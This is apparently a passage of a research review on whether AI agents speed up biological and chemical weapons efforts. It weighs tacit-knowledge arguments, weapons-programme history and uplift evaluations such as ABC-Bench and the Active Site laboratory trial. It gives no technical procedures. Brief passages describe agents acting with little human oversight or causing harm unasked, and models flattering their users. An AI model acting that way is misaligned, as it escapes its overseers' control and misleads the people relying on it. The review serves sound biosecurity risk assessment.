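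Agents' successes in legitimate science are stronger evidence that they would help experts than that they would help non-experts, because skilled people set the questions and checked the answers. Money is not much of an obstacle for many governments, which could afford an effort on the scale of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

Agents might also let a programme run with a smaller staff, so that it recruits less and has fewer people who might talk. This may be part of what the Forum means when it suggests that agents could reduce "detection opportunities". States seem to be interested in AI for sensitive biology. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five worrying uses of its models and, as Bettelheim and Owens report, associated "significant dual-use research efforts" with "state actors of concern".

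Still, agents would help a state that already has scientists and laboratories least in the areas where it is already strong. Other participants at the roundtable were reluctant to generalise about how fast AI would help, cautioning that tacit knowledge, variable experiments and poor data continue to constrain biology. If a programme spends most of its time waiting for experiments, faster design work only adds to the number waiting to be run. The argument that agents speed up experts' work would be false if well-equipped laboratories that adopted agents finished their projects no sooner than those that didn't. Legitimate laboratories could test this without doing any weapons work.

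### Agents with little human control

The Frontier Model Forum's remaining category, "Agentic systems/Loss of control", covers two different situations. In one, a person gives an agent a harmful goal and leaves it to do most of the work. The argument is the same as for any other attacker, novice or expert, except that people take part in fewer of the steps. Each step handed to the agent leaves one fewer chance for someone to hesitate, make a mistake or attract attention. The Forum mostly discusses this situation. It expects autonomy and weaker oversight to make harmful activity harder to detect, interrupt or control, particularly with open-weight models that users can modify.

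In the other situation, an agent does something dangerous that nobody asked for. The numbered premises describe what agents can do for a person who wants a weapon, so they don't support this possibility. An agent acting on its own would need some reason to pursue a weapon, or would have to cause harm by accident. Making that case requires a separate argument about how agents acquire goals and how well people can supervise them. One expert whom Bettelheim and Owens quote makes a more modest point: "Once you add autonomy ... you create uncertainty that could be quite dangerous". This is a good reason to be cautious about giving agents control of laboratory equipment, but it isn't evidence that they will speed up anyone's weapons programme.

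This is the most speculative of the three cases. So far, agents have done best when people chose the problem and redirected them along the way. If that continues, agents with little human control will be less effective at weapons work than agents with a competent person in charge.

### How much weight the warnings carry

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned about AI in an annual speech on 13 October 2026. His greatest concern about its misuse was that terrorists might develop bioweapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that he said nobody had yet realised this potential, but warned that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift"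 if governments failed to put effective guardrails in place.

This is the barrier-to-entry argument, stated as a conditional forecast. MI5 has intelligence that academics and companies lack, so its concern deserves some weight. But the published accounts of the speech give no evidence about bioweapons that an outsider could assess, and they don't distinguish agents from chatbots. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reports that MI5 acted on its concern by launching an AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026, which draws on the UK AI Security Institute and other agencies.

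American specialists hold similar views. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts, and Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. That figure combines both answers, so it doesn't show how many thought AI was already having this effect. The experts thought the main threat was that AI would lower the barrier for less-skilled actors and states, and they worried more about biology that could cause a pandemic than about chemical attacks. Their answers suggest that the argument is mostly about biology and give little reason to extend it to the rest of CBRN.

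*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these exercises and the easiest to misread. It is a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's answers and may then change their own. It covered 24 AI risks and surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. Experts judged the severity of risks in their own areas. Those who assessed "weapons & cyberattacks" gave an average probability of 21% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) that it would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no new precautions, and 12% if they took "pragmatic" ones. When the whole panel chose three top concerns each, 26.8% included this risk, making it the most common choice.

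The 21% covers catastrophes from cyber weapons and autonomous weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones, so quoting it as the chance of a CBRN catastrophe would be a mistake. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a sufficiently expensive cyberattack would count. Readers can't work out from the published average how much of it comes from biology.

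Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They note that the panel's judgements agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is loose agreement, since a tenfold error would turn 21% into about 2%. They also deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" precautions short, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The drop from 21% to 12% therefore shows that the panel thought precautions would help, but not which ones.

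The study bears on agents only indirectly, because its main question was about harm from AI, not how much agents speed anything up. The experts' written reasons may be more useful. They believe many of the most severe risks get worse because developers race to be first to market. If so, competition could put more capable agents into use before anyone has tested them together with biological tools, the combination that worries the Frontier Model Forum.

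These warnings are also less independent than their number suggests. Panel members read much the same research and attend the same meetings, and many reason from the premises above rather than from separate evidence. Their agreement shows that informed people find the argument plausible, but its conclusion is still a forecast.

Some specialists are more worried about a sudden jump than a steady rise. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reports that one AI safety expert warned the Financial Times of "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio". Mythos is an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and the fear is that a single release could do something similar for biology before defenders can adapt. The comparison is reasonable for knowledge and design. But an agent looking for a software flaw can try thousands of ideas and learn almost at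 once which of them work, while biological experiments are seldom that quick or cheap.

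## The case that materials and hands-on skill still set the pace

Sceptics agree that agents speed up work on a computer, but they argue that weapons efforts mostly stall because people can't get the materials or equipment, can't do the physical work well enough, or run out of time and money repeating failed experiments. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review the evidence on biology and similarly find that AI provides uplift, but mainly with digital tasks.

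The main obstacle depends on the weapon, and for nuclear weapons it is fissile material. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the George Mason University researcher argues that the real barrier in biology is tacit knowledge. She says analysts wrongly assumed that access to materials matters as much in biology as it does for nuclear weapons. Because most biological equipment is dual-use and sold openly, they concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make.

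### What written instructions leave out

Even simple laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Olvera's example in *Tacit Knowledge* is pipetting, or moving small, exact amounts of liquid. Instructions may say to do it gently, but how gently depends on the liquid, the instrument and the conditions in the room, and some students need more than 50 attempts to get it right. A novice can ruin a sample without knowing why. One reader of the essay, who had worked with DNA, called this exaggerated and said that basic coordination and a first-year course are enough for most tasks. The reader may be right about most single steps, but Olvera's argument is about long projects, where many small judgements affect one another.

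In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that tacit knowledge is more than a collection of tips that an AI model could learn and pass on. It includes the skill of individuals, who may not know what they are doing right, and the skill of teams, which mostly disappears when a team breaks up because no member has all of it. An organisation's habits also affect whether people learn from one another. A weapons programme needs both kinds of skill and habits that help people learn, but a secret programme is usually organised in ways that make learning harder.

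Her best example is a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that received detailed instructions and samples for a biological weapon designed in Russia, but still took five years to produce it. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and they then had to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions.

This is strong evidence that documents are not enough. It is weaker evidence about agents because, unlike documents, they can answer questions. In that respect they are more like the visiting designers, whose help did work. But the designers had made the weapon before and could see what the staff were doing. An agent would have neither advantage unless its training data covered the process and someone gave it a good view of the work.

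Many working scientists also doubt that AI can match their practical judgement. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), an interview study, describes a workplace that considered using AI to place organoids, tiny lab-grown tissues, under a microscope but decided that a person would be more efficient and reliable. Another scientist said AI could help plan parts of an experiment but not the whole, because it lacked information about how the laboratory's stations fitted together. People may overrate their own skill, but these scientists had no obvious reason to refuse help with tedious work.

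### What past weapons programmes can show

The history of state programmes seems to support the sceptics. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025) counts only about two dozen countries with organised biological weapons programmes since 1900. Most of the programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have been able to spread biological agents on a large scale. American veterans told Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades to understand their agents well enough. Some former weapons scientists first told her that terrorists could easily do the same, but changed their minds when she asked them to go through every stage.

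But the arms-race article argues that successes were also few because states mostly saw little military use for biological weapons, and this and international norms kept them from trying harder. A small programme with no working weapon may therefore reflect a lack of interest as much as a lack of skill. The record of terrorism is hard to interpret for the same reason. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Most people with the skill evidently don't want to use it this way, so the rarity of attacks is weak evidence of how hard they are.

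Aum Shinrikyo is a better test because it had the motive and the money. The Japanese cult released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Its biological programme failed even though, according to Olvera, the cult had an estimated $1 billion and specialists who included doctors, engineers and microbiologists.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo to find out why the cult's weapons work struggled despite its money and trained staff. According to the findings, which Wittes (2011) reprints in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult's leaders did most of the important work themselves, which kept it secret but cut them off from people with the right skills. The hierarchy also gave resources to leaders with poor judgement. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo’s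 Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, blame the cult's trouble with engineering projects on fantastical thinking, its ideology and its capricious leadership.

Agents might have helped with some of this by reducing the need to recruit outsiders. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) made an early version of this argument. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes were held back because large teams are hard to coordinate in secret, so AI that lets a small group do the work of a large one could remove an important barrier. An agent would help less with a leader who refuses to hear bad news, and might make the problem worse, since language models tend to flatter their users.

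The CNAS study is not very reassuring either, because Aum kept trying after repeated failures and its chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. The study warns that failed attempts may be a sign of later success. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, who led the study, explained part of the difference between Aum's biological and chemical programmes. He said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe. If he is right, the argument from tacit knowledge is strongest for biology and less reassuring about chemical weapons, where prevention depends more on controlling materials.

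Some analysts see falling barriers in the same history. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the staff of three programmes. The American one employed about 4,500 people in the Second World War and the Japanese one about 3,000, while Aum had fewer than two dozen technical members. CSIS says the cult completed many of the necessary steps. But its biological weapons didn't work, so its example doesn't show that a small staff is now enough.

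### How much time a fast agent can save

Suppose a university team wants to find a coating that slows rust, a project that normally takes 40 weeks. The team spends 20 weeks at a computer, reading, designing coatings and analysing results, and 20 in the laboratory, preparing samples and waiting to see how they corrode. If agents make the computer work ten times faster, that work takes two weeks. The laboratory work still takes 20, so the whole project takes 22 weeks and is only about 1.8 times faster.

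More generally, if a share *p* of the time is digital and agents make that share *s* times faster, the project takes this fraction of its original time:

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

With *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 10, the fraction is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so the project is about 1.8 times faster. With *p* = 0.9, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, and the project is about 5.3 times faster. These values are illustrative, not taken from a real project. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law. Even if the digital work took no time, the first project could be at most twice as fast and the second ten times as fast.

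The formula treats laboratory time as fixed, but it may not be. Suppose the 20 weeks consist of ten two-week rounds of experiments. If agents suggest better coatings and the team needs only five rounds, the project takes 12 weeks and is 3.3 times faster. If their bad suggestions lead to three extra rounds, it takes 28 weeks and is only 1.4 times faster. An agent that writes and calculates quickly could therefore save less time than a slower one that chooses better experiments.

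The calculation also assumes that the team eventually succeeds. If nobody on the team can prepare a sample properly, it will still fail with agents, only sooner. Tacit knowledge therefore matters most for novices, who may never get a result however fast they work. The same agents might save a competent team months.

### Robots and tutors

Automation could speed up the laboratory work as well. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) reports that scientists are building AI-run laboratories to take over their most laborious and time-consuming tasks. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots that already run experiments around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy, though its title suggests that they still need people to fix them. Chan and colleagues give the example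 of BioMARS, in which agents write a procedure, turn it into instructions for a two-armed robot and watch for mistakes. It grew cells about as well as people did by hand.

Automation raises *p*, the share of the work that machines can accelerate. Suppose that the rust team spends ten of its laboratory weeks handling samples and ten waiting for them to corrode. If robots also did the handling ten times faster, *p* would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The project would then take 13 weeks, ten of them spent waiting, and would be about 3.1 times faster than with no acceleration. Biology has similar delays, because cells take time to grow however fast the robot is.

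Running such a facility takes skill too. *Creativity in the BioFoundry* (2026) is a study of scientists who use biofoundries, which are highly automated biology laboratories. The scientists can't see or handle their experiments directly, so they have to work out what went wrong from computer logs, which don't record some failures. They often rely on the facility's specialist staff. An attacker who used someone else's facility would have the same problem, and each request for help would give the staff a chance to notice something odd.

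Olvera adds that experts have to adjust today's automated systems for each new procedure. But even the most sceptical specialists Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose robots to eventually make much of this skill transferable. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon that will happen and who will have the robots.

Agents could also teach people to do the work by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI can already supply some kinds of tacit knowledge and give advice by video or audio during an experiment. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a multi-agent system that helped junior researchers successfully complete gene-editing experiments. Those researchers had some training and a working laboratory, so the result is better evidence about helping beginners in science than about helping people with no background.

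Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours that some doctoral students now ask a chatbot when they get stuck, instead of waiting for a monthly meeting with their professor. He acknowledges that this is anecdotal. He also cites a written test in which AI models diagnosed failed experiments better than virologists did, and concludes that tacit knowledge is not the permanent barrier some sceptics believe it is. Much of what experts call tacit may be many details that they have never had to write down. Moulange accepts that a written test can't measure physical skills such as holding a pipette. The test also does little to address Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about teams and organisations, because it presents one problem at a time.

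*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further, arguing that models can describe in words what a technical project needs to succeed. One of its examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive. This case seriously weakens the claim that practical work always takes a long apprenticeship. But it comes from chemistry, where Danzig thought recipes were more useful, so it is weaker evidence about work with living material.

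Other critics question how much skill an attacker needs. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. It argues that the simplest route to misuse takes only foundational skills, and that specialists rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. If that is right, the skill barrier is weak even without AI, and agents add less uplift than people fear, because an ordinary laboratory course could teach the same skills.

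Bad advice from a model can also look like a lack of skill in the novice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that models often gave wrong answers in a 2025 laboratory trial with novices, and that newer models do better. Part of the barrier may therefore shrink as models improve, even without better robots.

### Information and the ability to act on it

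*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, the position paper on agents' laboratory weaknesses from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that the debate confuses "informational assistance" with "executable scientific agency". A model that explains a procedure gives informational assistance. An agent has executable agency if it can get the procedure carried out, for example by sending instructions to robots and changing them when results come back.

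The distinction affects who seems most dangerous. Someone working at home with an agent gets information but still has to do the physical work, while a group with an automated laboratory can turn the agent's plans into experiments. The paper therefore looks at combinations of actors and facilities. It identifies well-funded non-state groups and some kinds of attack on agriculture as the main near-term concerns, and recommends stronger checks at the point where digital plans become physical work.

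This is the most useful form of the sceptical argument, because it covers both where agents could make a difference and where they couldn't. But a group that can afford an automated laboratory can probably afford scientists too, so the agent may add little to what the group could already do. Chan and colleagues see the same limit for states, but add that even a small improvement could have serious effects in a programme with skilled staff and advanced equipment.

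Automation also works best when the procedure is already settled, but Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests that weapons programmes spend years adapting procedures that don't work. The groups of concern in the ICML paper would benefit most if they could skip that stage. Groups without their own facilities might also become a danger by ordering work remotely from commercial laboratories, but only if those laboratories failed to notice what they were being asked to do.

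### Looking past the lone attacker

Much of the public debate focuses on one person using a chatbot to start a pandemic. Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that this focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" has led companies and governments to neglect states, terrorist groups and other weapons. Making a chemical weapon involves different steps from making a virus, so testing whether a model can help with one is a poor guide to whether it can help with the other. They criticize some AI companies for publishing results about pandemics without saying whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks.

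Ouagrham-Gormley also criticises the focus on lone actors, but she thinks it exaggerates the danger. In her view, it concentrates on designing a biological agent and ignores the later stages of production, testing and delivery, which need different skills and often go wrong. The two criticisms are compatible, because people could be too worried about individuals and not worried enough about organised groups. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed were more concerned about sophisticated actors than novices.

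A lack of skill may not be what holds states back. The US government said in April 2025 that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. AI agents might help programmes like these work faster, but according to the arms-race article, there is little reason to think that new technology will persuade other governments to start one. A government that sees no use for a biological weapon won't want one just because it has become easier to make.

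Pandemics deserve special attention because a virus that spreads could kill far more people than a chemical attack. But the most likely attack may be quite different from the worst one.

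## What tests of agents on biological and chemical tasks have found

Experiments can settle part of the argument over whether AI would speed up a weapons effort or only help with its easier stages. Some researchers have given agents computer-based biological tasks and scored the results, in one case comparing them with the work of trained biologists. Others have recruited people with little training, let some of them use AI models, and compared their performance with that of people who had only the internet.

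None of the main public studies has tested novices working with an agent in a laboratory. The laboratory trials gave people chatbots, and the tests of agents measured what the agents could do, not how much they helped anyone. Any estimate of how agents affect novices' laboratory work therefore relies on indirect evidence.

### Choosing and operating biological tools

Much of the case that agents will help non-experts depends on agents running specialised biological tools for people who can't. The Frontier Model Forum cites a RAND assessment on this point, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). It covered seven models, four closed and three open-weight, all working as agents with web access.

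The agents first answered 61 questions about which tool suited a job. Of these, 32 were plain questions about what a tool does, and 29 described a realistic design goal that carried some risk. The agents answered each question twice, once by choosing from a list of 53 tools and once with no list. On the plain questions, many models scored at or near 80% both with and without the list, and six of the seven passed 80% with it. Guessing from a list that long would seldom work, so the scores clearly reflect knowledge of the field.

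Every model did worse on the realistic scenarios. Refusals explain some of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also scored lower. The researchers wrote the scenarios as separate questions rather than adding context to the plain ones, so the scenarios may just have been harder. This makes the lower scores less convincing as evidence that agents can't apply what they know.

Lee and colleagues then had agents carry out small demonstration tasks with two tools. The agents often succeeded, but most did not succeed every time, and their reliability varied with the protein involved. Many failures came from mishandled data or mistakes agents made while working unattended. Adding biological detail to the instructions helped only in some cases, so even a user who knows a lot of biology may not know what to tell an agent.

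No people took part in the study, so it can't measure uplift. The researchers also didn't check, by computer or in a laboratory, whether any design would work. The study supports the Forum's statement that agents can handle "initial" tasks with biological tools, but it doesn't show that a novice could rely on an agent for the rest of a project.

### Agents against trained biologists

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, run as agents, with a group of biologists who could program and had doctorates or equivalent industry experience. The three tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, were a design task with well-documented methods, writing code for a laboratory robot, and a dual-use design problem with no published method. Each model attempted each task ten times. The biologists had up to five hours per task and spent 175 hours in total.

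The biologists averaged 0.33 on the documented design task (12 people), 0.20 on the robot task (nine people) and 0.22 on the problem with no published method (13 people). On each of the two documented tasks, at least one model got a perfect score in all ten attempts. The models were weakest on the problem with no published method. Three of the eight refused every attempt at it, so Liu and colleagues' claim that every model beat the median expert on every task can apply there only to the models that answered.

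Several factors may help explain the experts' low scores. SecureBio, the non-profit that built the test, notes in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that all three tasks involved programming, where agents most consistently outperformed people. The experts also varied in ability and probably in motivation, since they earned $200 for each task they finished. A serious group could pair a biologist with a programmer, but nobody tested the agents against such a pair. SecureBio considers the unpublished problem the more relevant comparison for biosecurity, and people were most competitive on it.

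The researchers also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using o4-mini-high, a 2025 OpenAI model. A person told the model where the materials were, loaded its code onto the robot and passed back any error messages. All three runs produced the intended DNA, a higher success rate than in simulation. The researchers attributed the difference to feedback, because the model received every error message in the laboratory until its code ran but did not always check its own work in simulation.

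Three runs of a routine procedure with a commercial kit are limited evidence, but they support the view that agents are most useful when the procedure is settled and the equipment is automated. They don't test what an agent would do if the code ran perfectly and the biology failed. SecureBio says the benchmark covers only a narrow part of what an attacker would need, and that the results do not establish that AI has lowered the threshold for making a biological weapon.

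The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported similarly mixed results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The best models scored almost 90% higher than experts, who scored 44%, on written questions about failed experiments. In a biological design task, agents could find the information they needed online even when given only a general goal. But they struggled to complete the whole design, for example because they put the parts together in the wrong order.

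AISI nevertheless suggests that AI help might cut this kind of design work from weeks to days. Both findings can be true if the person using the agent can spot and fix its mistakes. The weakness may also have shrunk since AISI's report, which covers models released up to October 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, got a perfect score on the documented design task in ABC-Bench, though the two tasks are not the same.

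Newer tests give agents longer tasks. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a Sequitur Research test that measures how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. The test is entirely simulated and uses harmless organisms. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes an evaluation of whether agents can recreate biological tools whose developers published only some of the details. These tests are closer to a whole project than a set of questions is, but a simulation contains only the difficulties its designers thought to include.

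### Novices working at a computer

The strongest evidence that AI helps novices comes from computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared people who could use several leading models from 2025 with people who had only the internet, across eight sets of tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each.

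AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase. This is a large gain, but the novices using AI were still wrong more than four times out of five. The headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. On a virology test, for example, the novices with AI scored 28%, the experts 22%, and novices without AI 5%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the results are better evidence that AI can substitute for an expert's quick answer than that a novice with AI is as good as an expert with time to think.

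The models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people did not use the models as well as they could have, partly because they sometimes relied on their own judgement when they should have relied on the model's answer. This suggests that agents, which need less steering, could help novices more than chatbots do. That is an inference, because nobody in the study delegated a whole task to an agent and then had to use the result.

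On one long task, novices with AI scored slightly lower than novices without it (0.53 against 0.58). The researchers had given everyone the most important scientific paper. The result is hard to interpret because part of the instructions was missing and there were some refusals, but it suggests that part of the models' value on other tasks came from finding and explaining the right information.

The study has other weaknesses. Much of the evidence came from the ten people who answered the written questions, a few of them found some questions posted online, and everyone knew whether they were using AI. Participants were overconfident. Those with AI scored about 45% on answers they said they were completely certain of, compared with about 35% for those without it. In a laboratory, such overconfidence would waste time, because a wrong answer can take weeks to discover.

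### Written plans

Several trials asked people to write a plan. AISI found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, or set of step-by-step instructions, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scored the protocols against a list of requirements and had some AI-written ones tried in a laboratory to check the scoring. The odds ratio does not measure whether people could have followed the protocols they wrote.

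An earlier RAND exercise found no such effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) recounts that RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (*p* = 0.64). If the models had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 64% of the time. But a test with 15 teams could detect only a very large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023. The same review describes a trial of GPT-4 that also had small groups and found no significant effect.

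RAND and AISI may have got different results because models improved, but their tasks also differed. RAND asked for a plan for a whole attack, while AISI asked for instructions for one piece of laboratory work. A model could write very good laboratory instructions and still add little to an attack plan.

The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a five-hour planning trial in which 20 novices used either an early version of Beam or another company's model, Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but with 20 people the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. Because every participant used AI, the trial can't show whether either model provides uplift over the internet. It tests only whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available. The trial involved no laboratory work, though Reflection is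 preparing laboratory trials for more capable models.

AI companies have run many of the other planning trials themselves. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift for novices and contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for using as few as eight to ten participants. Reassuring results from such small trials should carry little weight, although a company still has good reason to act on a worrying one.

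### Novices in a real laboratory

Trials of physical work are rarer because they take much longer and cost more. A Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared novices who used an AI reasoning model with novices who had only the internet. The pilot had ten participants, enough to try out a method but too few to measure an effect with confidence.

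*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five laboratory tasks, three of which modelled the core steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

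Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.759). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of about 27% with AI and 12% without it, so they overestimated both how well novices would do without AI and how much AI would help them.

Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a real benefit. If AI had doubled the internet group's success rate, the AI group would have had only about five more finishers, a difference that chance could easily hide. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect of mid-2025 chatbots on novices, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

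The AI group showed some signs of a moderate benefit. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

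An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model, was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is another reason to treat 1.4 as a rough estimate.

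More than half of the novices in the internet group succeeded at cell culture with no AI and no teacher, although the researchers had expected the task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. This fits the argument by Jia and colleagues that inexperience is a weaker barrier than many specialists assume, at least for basic skills. But very few participants completed the whole sequence, which fits the sceptics' argument that the difficulty lies in getting many steps right.

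Conditions in the laboratory were easier in some ways than an attacker's would be, and harder in others. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, turned off the models' safety filters and did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. But participants had only eight weeks, and they could not study outside their sessions or ask a person for help. Nobody knows which of these differences matter more.

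### Why good plans don't become good experiments

Model errors explain part of the gap. According to Hong and colleagues, the models gave useful instructions for cell culture but often recommended the wrong materials for a task that needed exact analysis of genetic sequences. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. In one example from the later reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. Newer models might therefore produce a better result in the same laboratory, but confirming this would require repeating the trial.

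Novices may also not know what to ask. Experts usually write the questions in biology tests, and their technical language already contains much of what a model needs. A novice looking at a cloudy flask may not know which details to mention. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and participants' belief that the models were helping them fell over the eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what careful work looks like.

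It isn't clear whether using the models more would have helped people do better. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, but AISI reports that in its internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model succeeded more often. Neither finding proves much about cause, since keen or capable people may both use a model more and work harder in the lab. AISI also says that novices in its studies could complete difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it gives no success rate for people without one.

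The gap exists even when agents do the work without a novice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in different settings, describes a 2025 study in which single agents and teams of agents operated a specialised microscope. Models that answered questions about the subject well could not reliably design, run and analyse the experiments. The study is one of the few published laboratory tests to include a multi-agent system, and its results give no reason to assume that dividing the work among agents removes the problem.

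Tests that use images chosen for scientific papers may also miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work. Partly for this reason, OpenAI built a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, which it introduces in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*.

Finally, a planning test ends when the plan is finished, so advice that would cause trouble three weeks later still gets full credit. A laboratory trial measures the combined effect of many things, including the model, the user's skill with it, manual ability, patience and luck. Figures from the two kinds of study, such as the 4.16 from the computer study and the 1.4 from the laboratory, therefore measure different things and shouldn't be placed on one scale or averaged.

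Trials may also understate what people could later do with the same models. In a reflection on the Active Site trial, published by METR (2026), a member of the research team points out that participants may be slow to learn how to use AI, and that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Agents are one such tool, although someone still has to give them the results of each experiment.

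The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. The METR article recommends regular trials, perhaps every six months, alongside the faster tests that companies run before each release. It also calls for work on how to test experts. They are harder to recruit, and their success is harder to define when the research is new. Chan and colleagues suggest that specialists in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill in what they don't know. These specialists would already have the laboratory skills that the novices lacked.

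Even a large effect in a trial would not translate directly into more attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, but it reflects how many other things an attacker would need.

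### How refusals lower the scores

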